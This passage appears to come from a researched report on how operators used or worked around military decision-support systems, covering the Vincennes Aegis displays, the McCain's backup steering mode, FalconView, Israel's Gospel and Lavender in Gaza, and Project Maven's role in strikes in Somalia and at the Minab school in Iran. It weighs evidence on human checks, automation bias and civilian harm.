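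The confusion of distance with altitude probably best explains the coordinator's reports, and the reused track number probably best explains the speed that others remembered. Scenario fulfilment is more convincing as an explanation of why nobody questioned the reports than of the reports themselves.

The displays made the error hard to catch. The large screens could not show altitude in real time. An operator's console gave the current altitude as a number, so to tell whether an aircraft was climbing, the operator had to remember the previous number and compare the two. Crist criticised the anti-air officer for not glancing at his console, which he thought would have shown at once that the altitude was increasing, but a single glance would have shown only the current altitude.

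Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA, wanted the Aegis display to show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. He had served in Vietnam on ships with forerunners of Aegis, and he says in *Machine Failing* that he ended up "literally screaming" at his boss about the display in the mid-1970s. RCA was using waterfall development, in which a team builds a system in fixed stages and users try it only when the design is nearly final. Jaffe recalls that the Navy's review of the software requirements amounted to one meeting of a few hours.

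A better display might not have saved the airliner. Crowe doubted that the altitude reports were decisive, because Rogers faced an unidentified aircraft that was heading straight for him and not answering. Crist thought the last report "may have been pivotal". Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the Aegis data alone.

Rogers had also changed how his crew used the system. Under the ship's standard arrangement, an anti-air coordinator managed the air picture. For the Gulf, Rogers moved his best anti-air officer to a seat beside him, where the officer also had to handle radio traffic with headquarters. A less experienced officer, who had not finished qualifying, took over as coordinator and became little more than a console operator. Crist concluded that the change had removed a double check on the operators' reports, though he did not think Rogers could have foreseen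 this.

### The McCain's backup mode

Nearly thirty years later, the commander of the destroyer USS John S. McCain gave up a safeguard in the steering system, apparently as a matter of routine. On 21 August 2017 the ship was overtaking the tanker Alnic MC in the crowded Singapore Strait when it turned into the tanker's path. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured, according to NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC*, a summary by the US transport safety board.

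The McCain's crew controlled its rudders and engines through touch screens at several stations, and could pass control from one station to another. Soule explains in a blog post on the board's findings that the ship usually ran in "backup manual" mode. This mode let any station take control on its own, whereas the computer-assisted modes required some action or acknowledgement by the other station.

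The McCain's commander told the board he believed backup manual gave a "more direct form of communication" with the steering. Commanders of other ships had told him they preferred it too. A mode like this makes sense in an emergency, when the station that has control may be damaged and unable to hand it over, but he was using it for ordinary sailing.

Shortly before the collision, the crew began to move engine control to a second station on the bridge, the lee helm. Steering control went there as well. Soule reports that it is unclear who transferred it, since both sailors involved said they were moving only the engines. The helmsman found that he could not steer and believed the steering had failed. But according to The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Releases Its Analysis of the USS John S McCain Collision*, steering was available the whole time at a different station.

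The ship's two propeller shafts were then turning at different speeds, which swung it further to the left. According to the Naval Safety Command, a helmsman at the emergency station in the stern took control three minutes later, also in backup manual mode. Without his knowing it, his station was already set to 33 degrees of left rudder, so the rudder swung hard left as soon as he took over. Control changed hands several more times, and the bridge crew did not notice that they were crossing the tanker's bow.

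Backup manual mode let steering move to the lee helm without the helmsman's agreement, and later let the stern station take over without anyone first comparing rudder settings. The NTSB lists the mode only as a contributing factor. It gives the probable cause as the Navy's poor oversight of the ship, which led to insufficient training and inadequate bridge procedures. The crew also failed to warn nearby ships by radio that their own ship had lost steering. According to the board's findings, as reprinted by PassageMaker, this deprived the tanker's master of information he needed to avoid the collision.

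The US Navy acknowledged that nobody on the bridge, including the commander, had been properly trained to work the console when steering failed. The crew looked for a breakdown that had not happened. Their lack of training matters for judging the workaround, because a crew who understood backup manual mode would have had good reason to suspect that another station had taken the steering, and could have checked.

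The safety board also found that the design of the touch screens had made the crew's errors more likely. In August 2019 the Navy announced that it would replace them with mechanical controls on its destroyers, starting in the summer of 2020, as Professional Mariner reported. A pair of physical throttles would make it much easier to see that the two engines were at different settings. But mechanical controls do not by themselves require the crew at one station to ask the crew at another before taking over, so the change fixes only part of the problem.

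The bridge system had operated for years without a major accident, according to gCaptain, because sailors found ways to make do with it. Their success probably hid the danger. An acknowledgement step helps only when someone presses the wrong button. Until that happens, a commander who goes without it sees only that his controls respond faster.

### How pilots built their own planning software

Some crews have gone further and built a replacement for the tool they were given. The mapping program FalconView grew out of more than a decade of such efforts by US Air Force pilots. Lindsay, who used it as a naval officer and later interviewed the people behind it, traces these efforts to 1981, when two pilots of A-10 attack aircraft began writing flight-planning software on a home computer.

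At the time, pilots planned missions with paper charts, tracing turns around coins and measuring distances with string. The two pilots showed their program to a general, who then bought a small computer for every squadron in his command. By 1983 they and a colleague had written FPLAN, which calculated routes and fuel and held a database of navigation points and radio frequencies. Their wives typed in each update and mailed the floppy disks to other pilots.

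The 1986 version of the Air Force's official planning system was the size of a refrigerator and took four people to lift. Unlike FPLAN, it could display digital maps and load a mission onto the data cartridge that a pilot plugs into an F-16. The Air National Guard was low on the list to receive it, so two of its majors had a device made that loaded the cartridge from an ordinary PC. They carved the first prototype out of wood. The command in charge of the official system objected that the device was unsafe, but aircrew found it more reliable than the official machine.

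One of the two majors, Robert Sandford, then got leftover year-end money for a laptop mapping program. Engineers at Georgia Tech wrote FalconView for $475,000 under an existing Army contract for simulation software, and the first tested version reached F-16 crews in June 1994. Sandford restricted it to the F-16 at first because he had watched the official programme try to serve every kind of aircraft and satisfy none.

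The managers of the official system tried to hold back FalconView, the pilots' software. They demanded that pilots not be able to alter a route on its map, but the next version allowed it. By 1997 FalconView had about 13,000 users. The Air Force dismissed the director of the official programme and ordered the programme to adopt FalconView.

One user told Georgia Tech that the program had cut his planning time from four and a half hours to 20 minutes, though this is only his estimate. By the program's twentieth anniversary, according to GTRI's *The Bird's Eye* (2014), people were also using it to track suspicious vehicles at the US border. Lindsay puts its total cost at about $20 million. The Joint Mission Planning System, the official program meant to replace it, was due to cost more than $1 billion in its first decade and had no certified version in service by early 2006.

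That comparison makes FalconView look somewhat better than it was. FalconView relied on digital maps that the government had produced for the official systems, and the $20 million presumably excludes their cost. Some aircraft, including the F-117 stealth fighter, still needed the official planning system. Lindsay also points out that FalconView was only partly the work of its users, since full-time engineers wrote the code while officers set the priorities and sometimes programmed a prototype to show what they meant.

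Lindsay acknowledges the drawbacks of home-made military software. Officers change jobs every couple of years and seldom write manuals that would let others maintain their programs after they leave. Their careers depend on flying, not programming. Nobody checks their work for security or for conflicts with other systems, and many users disguise their programs as Office documents because the military has not approved more powerful programming tools for their computers. FalconView's disc included the video game Doom for three years, until security managers at one squadron objected. The game seems to have done no harm, but malicious software could have spread the same way.

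### What separates a useful adaptation from a dangerous one

FalconView's developers knew which restriction they were removing and what it was for. The whole official planning computer was classified because it could display secret intelligence about enemy air defences. This made it hard to distribute, even to crews who only wanted to plot a route. FalconView kept that kind of information in small separate files on classified machines, so the program and its maps could be unclassified and easier to distribute.

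The commander of the McCain could say what he gained from backup manual mode, but it is much less clear that he or his crew had thought about what they were giving up. The same is true of Rogers, who put his best officer where he most wanted him and lost a second person watching the air picture, and of the Patriot commanders who put their launchers on standby in 2003.

Whether the developers hear about the change also matters. Sandford was still flying while FalconView was being written, and after a transfer he visited the engineers every month. Developers on the official programme also learned from the pilots when the Air Force told them in 1989 to copy FPLAN's interface. The McCain's commander, by contrast, had discussed backup manual mode with other commanders, who could confirm that they liked it but could not redesign the console. If the designers had known how common it was to use this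 mode, they could have asked what was wrong with the normal modes, or at least added a clear warning when steering moved to another station.

The comparison is not entirely fair to the ships' crews. Mistakes with planning software are easier to catch than mistakes with a missile system or a ship's rudder, because a pilot can check a route before take-off.

A problem that developers know about may persist if nobody with authority will act on it. Jaffe, an RCA engineer with combat experience, told the company what operators would need to see and asked for an altitude indicator. After the shootdown, Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider putting altitude on the large screens and find a way to make the transponder handset follow the aircraft automatically. In August 1988, more than ten years after Jaffe's request, US defense secretary Frank Carlucci said that the Navy would modify the displays,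 according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

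## How did Israeli forces use Gospel and Lavender in Gaza?

Israeli intelligence officers used two decision-support systems, Gospel and Lavender, to find targets in Gaza. The public evidence consists of official statements, a few orders and slides that journalists obtained, and testimony from officers, nearly all of them anonymous. Describing military technology without government approval is a crime in Israel, according to a December 2024 Washington Post investigation that the NZ Herald reprinted. No public records of the systems' use are comparable to the ship's tapes, which the US Navy could check against the crew's memories after the Vincennes shot down the airliner.

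The war began on 7 October 2023, when Hamas-led militants killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and took roughly 250 hostages. More than 15,000 Palestinians died in the first two months of the air campaign that followed, according to the Gaza health ministry, which does not separate civilians from fighters.

### What the two systems do

Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, combines satellite images, intercepted communications and other data to point analysts to buildings and other sites that an armed group may be using, such as a tunnel, a buried rocket launcher or a militant's home. A former military leader told the Post that image recognition had cut a week of searching through satellite photographs to 30 minutes.

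Lavender gives almost every one of Gaza's 2.3 million residents a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a militant, according to +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. Engineers train the software on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It learns which features those people share and looks for them in everyone else. Three people familiar with the systems told the Post that a score could rise if someone was in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changed address and phone number. Officers choose a threshold, and anyone who scores above it becomes a potential target.

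Other programs take over from there. One of them, called "Where's Daddy?", alerts an officer when a marked person enters the family home.

### The designed function in the military's words

The Israel Defense Forces published their own account of the two tools in June 2024 and last updated it in October 2026. The IDF (2024) describe Lavender as "a general-purpose database" that organises and cross-references existing intelligence about members of armed groups, while Gospel suggests objects for analysts to examine. They say neither tool may be the sole basis for identifying a target. A trained analyst must examine the intelligence independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the result, and an operational commander decides whether to strike.

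In a statement to the Guardian in April 2024, preserved in the AI Incident Database, the Israeli military denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. A spokesman added that Lavender was not a list of people eligible for attack. UPI (2024) found the distinction between Lavender and such a list unclear. Israel claims the right to attack any Hamas target, so a database of supposed Hamas members would in effect be a list of potential targets.

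On this account, the human checks are part of the design, and an officer who accepts a name without looking at the intelligence behind it is not using the tool as designed.

Israeli officers had described the tools differently before the criticism began. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of the data science centre of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, presented a system that rated people by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, in footage obtained by +972 Magazine. He stressed that people make the final decisions. But if the system was Lavender or a forerunner, the military's denial that it tries to predict who is a terrorist is hard to accept. An official statement on 2 November 2023 also praised Gospel for using automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace".

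Yossi Sariel, who commanded Unit 8200 from 2021, had written a book under a pen name in which he called people a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets. The book leaves the decision to attack with humans but focuses on saving their time. As with Patriot, an officer could find official sources to support opposite views of what the designers wanted.

In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the German site netzpolitik.org, Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak argue that Lavender itself violates international humanitarian law. If they are right, better checking would not have made its use lawful.

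### What the officers told +972 Magazine

The officers said that in earlier wars Israel bombed only senior commanders in their homes, and staff researched each one at length. After 7 October the military decided to treat every member of Hamas's armed wing as a target who could be bombed at home. It had not routinely tracked junior members, so it turned to Lavender, which at its peak marked about 37,000 people.

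The sources said that the military approved automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, after staff had checked a sample of its output. Officers no longer had to look at the underlying intelligence or ask why the system had marked someone. For suspected junior militants, the only remaining identity check was whether the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their ranks. A senior officer whom the magazine calls B. said he had "zero added value as a human" and spent about 20 seconds on each target, often just listening to a voice.

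B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a militant gave his phone to someone else. The check would catch the error if that person was his wife but not if it was his son or brother.

The sources put Lavender's error rate at about 10 per cent. Staff had manually checked a random sample of several hundred marked people and found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. The sample was large enough, since even 300 cases would give a figure accurate to within about four percentage points, but the result applied only to the threshold in use at the time. B. said that officers attacked at a lower threshold on days without enough targets, and that under broader definitions of "Hamas operative" the system began to mark police and civil defence workers. Another source said that the training data had included such workers. If the staff who checked the sample used an equally loose definition,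 they would have counted some civilians as correctly marked.

The size of the list is another reason to doubt that the error rate stayed at 10 per cent. If 90 per cent of the 37,000 people on it were correctly identified, it contained 33,300 militants. But Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza, according to +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, a November 2023 investigation of Gospel. Members of Islamic Jihad could make up the difference, but Lavender would also have had to find nearly everyone in Hamas. The error rate was therefore probably higher than 10 per cent when the list was at its peak.

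Later reporting adds to the doubts about the data. Six officers told the New York Times that the databases of suspects were sometimes out of date, according to *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024). An Associated Press investigation carried by Fortune (2025) and based partly on internal documents also named faulty data and flawed algorithms among the ways target selection could go wrong.

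### How long did the checks take?

The 20-second figure comes from one officer describing his own work. It covers only the identity check, after which someone still had to estimate how many civilians the strike would kill.

The Post, which interviewed more than a dozen people, reported that vetting a suggestion from Gospel or Lavender took between three minutes and five hours. Even three minutes is nine times as long as B. reported. But its investigation also supports much of what he said. Two people said the military had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction and cut this to one at the start of the war. Another person said that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male. A soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating Lavender's output.

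Kingsley had the most sources, more than 100 soldiers and officials, and over 25 of them had helped to vet, approve or strike targets. At least eight officers said that the amount of verification varied from unit to unit. Some units would confirm a suspect only after overhearing him talk about his role in Hamas's armed wing. Three officers said that in other units a man's presence in Lavender was enough to confirm him. The military denied that this was its policy and said that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

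The early reports were therefore probably accurate about how some units dealt with low-ranking suspects in the first weeks, but too broad as a description of the whole military. The six officers also do not fully agree about dates. One said mass strikes on junior militants ended after a week or two, about when others said the automatic use of Lavender's lists began.

The number of news reports also makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is. The Guardian's April 2024 account used the same six officers as +972 Magazine, so it does not confirm their story independently. The two American newspapers did their own interviews, but their sources were anonymous, so outsiders cannot rule out some overlap. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, concludes that the military used the tools more for speed than for accuracy. Its author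 had argued after the first reports on Gospel that such a system had a more limited role.

### How commanders set the permitted civilian harm

The evidence here is better because it includes written orders, which the New York Times verified with officers familiar with them. Kingsley describes an order issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October that allowed mid-ranking officers to risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike, including strikes on the lowest-ranking fighters. In previous wars the limit had rarely reached ten. A second order, on the evening of 8 October, allowed strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total, and the leadership removed that cap two days later. From 5 November officers needed special permission to endanger more than ten civilians when striking low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat to Israeli infantry.

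The officers who spoke to +972 Magazine remembered a limit of 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. The military's protocol had levels of zero, five, ten and 20, so 15 may have been a local limit, or the officers may have misremembered.

The IDF maintain that commanders weigh the military advantage of each strike against the expected harm individually, never by category. This is compatible with a ceiling of 20 civilian deaths, since an officer could still refuse to kill 15 civilians to reach one foot soldier. However, the magazine's sources said nobody did this weighing for junior targets. The orders show that the ceiling existed, but the only evidence of how officers treated it is anonymous testimony.

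The Israeli military often used a crude model to estimate how many civilians were in a building. It divided Gaza into 620 sectors and used phone signals to estimate what share of residents remained in each. Officers then assumed that each building had emptied at the same rate as its neighbourhood. A soldier told the Post that in one campaign a display turned green if a building's estimated occupancy was 25 per cent or less, and the case could then go to a commander. Human Rights Watch (2024) also examined the evacuation-monitoring tool, using material that the military had posted online, apparently by mistake.

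Kingsley describes a house on the edge of Gaza City where 16 people had lived before the war. At 25 per cent occupancy, the model would have estimated that four people were inside. When a bomb hit the house on 16 November 2023, 52 people were there because relatives had moved in. Survivors counted at least 42 dead. The military said it was aiming at a tunnel. Lavender had no known part in this strike, but the case shows that a limit on civilian casualties gives little protection when the estimate of how many people are inside is wrong.

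Records from outside the Israeli military also suggest that it changed what it permitted. The monitoring group Airwars counted 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people (*Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians*). In 2025 journalists obtained a classified Israeli database with a count of about 8,900 militants killed. According to Common Dreams, this implied that at least 83 per cent of the dead were civilians.

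That percentage does not measure how often Lavender wrongly marked people as militants. If every target had been a militant and each strike had also killed five civilians, 83 per cent of the dead would still have been civilians.

### Deference, orders or overload?

Some of the testimony fits automation bias. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and that officers reduced their checks once the system seemed right most of the time. But the officers also said they knew about the 10 per cent error rate, and that the protocol was to go ahead because the results were statistically acceptable. This describes people following a rule that let them ignore known errors, rather than automation bias. Interviews cannot show how readily the same people would have accepted bad advice if they had been free to check it, though researchers have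 since run experiments on this with Israeli personnel.

Deference may have been a bigger problem higher up the chain of command. Former officials told the Post that reports to senior commanders did not indicate whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source. The military presents the commander's decision as a separate safeguard, but it is a weaker one if the commander does not know where a finding came from and so cannot judge how far to trust it or how closely to check it.

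The best-supported explanation for the brief checks is that commanders' rules made them the procedure. Written orders widened the set of targets and raised the amount of harm permitted. Five officers told Kingsley that many of their colleagues were encouraged to propose a set number of targets each day. A source in the military's targeting division told +972 Magazine that "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate".

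Ben Daniel (2026) contends in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that AI made mass bombing look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. The pressure to hit more targets may have started with the government. According to a summary of Daniel's investigation by Turkey's state news agency, Anadolu Ajansı (2026), the chief of staff told the cabinet 48 hours into the campaign that 1,500 targets had been hit, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000.

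None of the orders that journalists have described told analysts to rely on Lavender alone. The claim that analysts were told to do so rests on testimony, and differences between units suggest that local commanders had some discretion. One source told +972 Magazine that he once added about 1,200 people to a tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

The third explanation is that the tools produced more targets than the staff could examine. Israel struck about 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, or about 430 a day, compared with 136 a day in 2021 and at most 122 in 2014. Eleven officers and officials told Kingsley that the air force used up much of its list of vetted targets within days. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) notes that the military does not appear to dispute using technology to produce more targets. However, the military denies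 that this made targeting less careful, and told the Post that the tools had "minimised collateral damage".

The table roughly estimates how much a staff shortage could explain. The Post reported that about 300 soldiers worked around the clock in the target centre. The estimate assumes that 100 of them were on duty at any time and spent all their time checking Lavender's 37,000 names.

| Time per check | Total hours of work | Time for 100 people, day and night |
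|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 | 2 hours |
| 3 minutes | 1,850 | 19 hours |
| 1 hour | 37,000 | 15 days |
| 5 hours | 185,000 | 77 days |

The real analysts had other work, including suggestions from Gospel, so these times are too short. Even so, while overload can explain why nobody spent five hours on each name, it can hardly explain stopping at 20 seconds. One source who defended the practice said instead that a junior militant was not worth an officer's time.

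The amount of work also depended on commanders' decision to attack junior militants at home. Commanders would have struggled to carry out that decision without software like Lavender, because Israel did not know who most of those militants were before the war.

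## How did Project Maven's use grow from video analysis to targeting at speed?

Israel built Gospel and Lavender to find targets, whereas similar US software grew out of a project to analyse video. The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to recognise objects in video from its drones, using computer vision software. Less than nine years later, a system developed from the project helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in Iran in a single day.

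### From drone video to the Maven Smart System

During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, US drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. The satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day's images from its satellites. Maven's software did the first review, counting people and vehicles and marking objects of interest, and analysts checked its labels.

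Analysts watched drone video partly to find people and vehicles to attack, so sorting it faster could lead to more strikes. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) describes the project's purpose more broadly than CSIS does, as combining drone, radar, satellite and text data to speed up targeting. By December 2017 US forces were using the software in Iraq, Syria and Somalia.

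Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took its place. Palantir built the Maven Smart System, which shows intelligence from many sources on one map. "Maven" can therefore mean either the whole Pentagon programme or this product.

In the Pentagon's demonstrations, a yellow box appears around a possible target in live video. The user selects it and compares nearby aircraft or other weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike. An algorithm can rank these options. The user then orders the attack and watches the result, all in the same program. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this used to take eight or nine systems, and that people moved detections between them by hand.

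For years the Pentagon did not publicly connect Maven with particular strikes. According to Airwars, it first did so after US forces hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in February 2024. The chief technology officer of Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, said computer vision had helped identify the targets.

| | 2017–2019 | 2024–2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Mark objects in drone video | Combine intelligence, propose targets, match them with weapons | The same, with language models to summarise and sort information |
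| Users | Analysts and forces in a few war zones | More than 20,000 people by May 2025 | Perhaps 80,000, including NATO allies |
| Data | Mainly drone video | 179 sources at Central Command | More than 179 sources |
| Pace | No published figure | Over 85 targets in one night | Over 1,000 targets in 24 hours |
| Human checks | Analysts confirm labels; staff carry targets between systems | Users confirm labels and can order a strike from the same screen | Policy still requires a person to select every target |

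CSIS extrapolated the figure of 80,000 from Palantir's claim that the number of users doubles every six months. The number of targets depends on the president's orders as well as the software, so the two figures for pace are not a fair measure of the software's progress. The United States was retaliating for one drone attack in February 2024 and starting a war in 2026.

The clearest change in the human checks is that fewer people need to handle a target before a strike. Each of the old transfers between systems put the target in front of someone who might have noticed a problem, although nobody designed the transfers as safeguards. CSIS says the Maven Smart System can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but its evidence covers speed and staffing, not how often the targets were correct.

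On 9 March 2026, in the second week of the war against Iran, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg told officials that the system would become a program of record, a status that gives it a lasting place in the Pentagon's budget.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia

Somalia was one of the first places where US forces tried Maven. The software reached Baledogle airbase in December 2017, according to journalist Katrina Manson's 2026 book on the project, the main source for its early years. US special forces there were fighting al-Shabaab, an Islamist insurgent group. Engineers had trained the software on thousands of hours of drone video from Somalia before it arrived.

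Shabibi compared Airwars's records for the two years before and after that date in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (The Intercept, November 2026). The figures below come from a summary of that article, Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), except for the deaths per strike and the last column, which are calculated from the summary's figures.

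| | Two years before | Two years after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 | 3.2 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | At least 1.4 |

If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, the 153 strikes would have killed about 60. So about 35 of the 54 additional civilian deaths correspond to the larger number of strikes, and the other 19 to more deaths per strike.

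The higher toll per strike is weak evidence that targeting got worse. One in seven strikes before Maven is about nine strikes, and one in five afterwards is about 31. With numbers this small, the difference could easily be due to chance.

The rules of engagement had also changed. In March 2017 President Donald Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities". According to The Intercept (2020), this meant the military no longer had to be nearly certain that a strike would not injure or kill noncombatants. Shabibi adds that the administration let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and that the military came to use private contractors more. Any of these changes could have raised the number of strikes, the deaths per strike or both.

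The dates make it even harder to isolate Maven's effect. The looser rules came about nine months before the software, so the "before" period includes strikes under both the old and new rules. Comparing only those nine months with the period after December 2017 would be fairer because the looser rules applied throughout both, though nine months may contain too few strikes to show much.

Later strike counts suggest that policy strongly affects how often the US strikes. Common Dreams cites a tally of 63 US strikes in Somalia in 2019, compared with 51 during Joe Biden's four years as president. The Pentagon was expanding Maven during Biden's term, so having the software did not make more strikes inevitable.

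But Maven may also explain part of the increase in strikes, because its purpose was to find more targets and speed up the targeting cycle. If it succeeded in Somalia, it led to some of the 89 additional strikes and some of the deaths they caused. Only a record of which strikes used the software could confirm this, and the Pentagon rarely discloses that information. The investigation acknowledges that other factors contributed and that it is almost impossible to establish AI's role in a large enough sample of cases.

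Common Dreams quotes an Airwars minimum of 92 civilian deaths from US strikes in Somalia since 2007, but the two periods in the table alone add up to 104. Either Airwars has revised its records or the two totals cover different sets of strikes.

According to Manson, Maven's first models detected objects with an accuracy below 30 per cent in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes below 10 per cent. These figures may not apply to Somalia, because the training video came from there. Colin Carroll, who led the integration of Maven, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars, and she writes that "the operational risks of messing up weren't as high" there. That may explain why US forces were willing to try immature software in Somalia, but it does not show that the software caused any particular death.

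The Intercept's article includes no reply from the Pentagon. A Palantir spokesperson said that Maven's technology is critical to deterring wars and to protecting civilians when wars happen, but gave no figures for Somalia. Shabibi found no evidence that the software reduced civilian harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair reading of these numbers, but they also don't show that the software made targeting less accurate.

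### The vehicle at Barisha

Maven's role in one strike in Syria is easier to trace. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance was on the compound, but according to Manson, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack.

Shabibi combines this with the testimony of a farm labourer named Barakat, whose friends were driving him home from an olive press about 300 metres from the raid. Barakat told the American broadcaster NPR that helicopters arrived and suddenly hit them. He lost his right arm, and his friends Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo died. The US military rejected his claim that it had harmed civilians. It opened a second review after NPR investigated, but never released the results.

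If this account is right, Maven worked as designed, because it detected a vehicle that was there. But detecting a vehicle does not show who is inside or why they are there. The commander had to judge that during a raid, presumably with very little time. On this account, the three men might well have driven past unnoticed if Maven had not been running. Barisha would still count as a success in a test of how accurately Maven detects vehicles.

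Barisha doesn't fit automation bias well either, because the commander could have been wrong about the threat even if Maven was right about the vehicle. The commander would have needed more information about the people in the vehicle, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that the software provided any.

### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American officials said the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary that cites Reuters, reports that Maven was used in almost all of 13,500 US strikes.

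O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war and 13,000 in the first month. The monthly total averages about 430 a day, roughly the rate at which Israel struck Gaza in the first 35 days of its campaign.

Sources disagree about what the software did on the first day. CSIS writes that US forces used Maven to "help strike" the 1,000 targets, ten times as many as it says were possible before the system existed. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the language model inside Maven "suggested" about 1,000 targets. Software can help strike targets without suggesting them, for example by helping a staff schedule attacks on targets that people chose years earlier.

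The first claim is better supported, at least for fixed sites. Former military officials told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that Central Command keeps a list of these sites, which the United States has compiled over decades and military lawyers examine. They said the military currently uses AI mostly for unknown or moving targets. Many of the first day's targets were therefore probably on this list before the war, and Maven's main contribution may have been to turn a long list into a schedule of attacks.

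A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but each check could have taken longer, because many people can check targets at the same time and, according to the former officials, reviewers normally go over a list one or two days before the strikes. If each target took an hour to check, 125 people each working one eight-hour shift could check a thousand in a day. Whether Central Command had enough reviewers, and how long they took, is not public.

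Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said that AI let his planners do hours or days of work in seconds, according to Defense One (2026). But O'Connor, citing the news site Axios, reports that Cooper told the White House and the Pentagon that his list of targets was mostly exhausted by July. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory.

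### The strike on the school at Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Teachers had begun calling parents to collect their children, but many parents had not arrived when the first missile struck. Airwars (2026) identified by name 157 people who died, 123 of them children. An Iranian prosecutor put the total at 156, and earlier reports went as high as 175.

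*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The building had once been part of the compound, but satellite images show that a wall separated the two between 2013 and 2016. Playground markings were also visible from space. Reuters found that the school had a website with photographs of its pupils and appeared in a local business directory.

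Trump blamed Iran, but within two weeks The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary US military inquiry had found the United States responsible. People briefed on the inquiry said that Central Command officers had produced the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency. A Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also pointed to an error on the target list.

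The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. Cooper told Congress in May that the incident "correlated" with a US strike, but said that the school was on "an active IRGC [Revolutionary Guards] base". The Pentagon gave the full investigation to a general from outside Central Command. According to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent, lawmakers said the general submitted a first version in April and Central Command had held on to it since. The Pentagon had not published the findings by 26 November, according to O'Connor. Everything known about them comes from officials who spoke to journalists.

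### What part did AI play at Minab?

More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon on 12 March whether Maven had identified the school as a target, according to Air Force Times. No public evidence shows that it did. Albergotti's sources thought the base had been on Central Command's list for a long time and blamed the people who compile and check such lists. Other officials described the strike as human error, whatever the inquiry might find about AI, according to Futurism's account of New York Times reporting. Human error could include relying on software for something it cannot do.

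Albergotti wrote in March that analysts either missed public information about the school or failed to put it in the targeting database. Later reporting suggests that at least one analyst had noticed the change at the site. Bloomberg reported on 19 September, citing officials involved in the unpublished inquiry, that flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI had all contributed to the attack on the school. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of the American reporting, adds that US analysts recorded the change in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database.

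The same summary, which gives the most specific account of AI's part, says some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information in the basic intelligence on a target. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

If both statements are true, staff were counting on a check that the supplier did not consider part of its job. This kind of over-reliance is easy to miss because nobody had to follow a wrong recommendation; people only had to assume that the data were current because no warning appeared. Some staff at Minab seem to have counted on the computer to catch their mistakes, the reverse of the Army's earlier reliance on Patriot crews to catch the computer's.

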